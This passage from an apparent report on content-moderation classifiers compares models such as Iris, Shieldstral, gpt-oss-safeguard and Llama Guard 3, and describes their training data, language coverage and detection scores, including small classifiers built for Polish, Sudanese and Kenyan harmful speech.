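Models that reason before answering tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also discards many correct flags. Iris gives more graded scores, but Ovalle and colleagues built the test around their own policy. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris and Shieldstral had nearly equal average F1 scores, 0.816 and 0.819.

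Training Iris took 167,339 examples, far more than the moderation team has, and language models labelled most of them. A panel of models labelled 60,361, agreeing with the human majority on 83% to 88% of a checked sample, and a larger model scored the other 106,978. To protect rare kinds of harm, Ovalle and colleagues limited how often a harmful text of one kind served as a negative example for another. They did not make extra copies, and they did not report a score without the limit.

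Language is another reason to train a local classifier. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on exam questions rather than moderation, as *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges. On those questions, the larger model's best score was 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. On the Taiwanese prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7.0% of safe texts, the most of any model tested, against 0.2% for the locally trained classifier. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, and about 69% of the missed prompts were gossipy questions in a local style that sound harmless if taken literally. Chu and colleagues also chose a small, non-reasoning model because it runs on cheap hardware.

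Small languages often lack data for some kinds of harm. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, was trained on 26,248 texts. Many came from collections labelled only for hate, so hate is well covered and other categories are scarce. Its developers combine synthetic examples with a loss that gives less weight to easy cases.

Peacebuilders in Sudan and Kenya worked with example counts closer to the moderation team's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) describes a Sudanese hate-speech classifier trained with 349 hateful examples, 8.5% of its training data. Its macro-F1 was 0.673, compared with 0.589 for a ready-made Arabic model and 0.527 for the keyword filter the peacebuilders had used before. The classifier still found only 39% of the hateful texts, and 42.5% of its flags were correct. The Kenyan classifier, which looked for hostility between political camps, had 70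 positive examples and a macro-F1 of 0.606.
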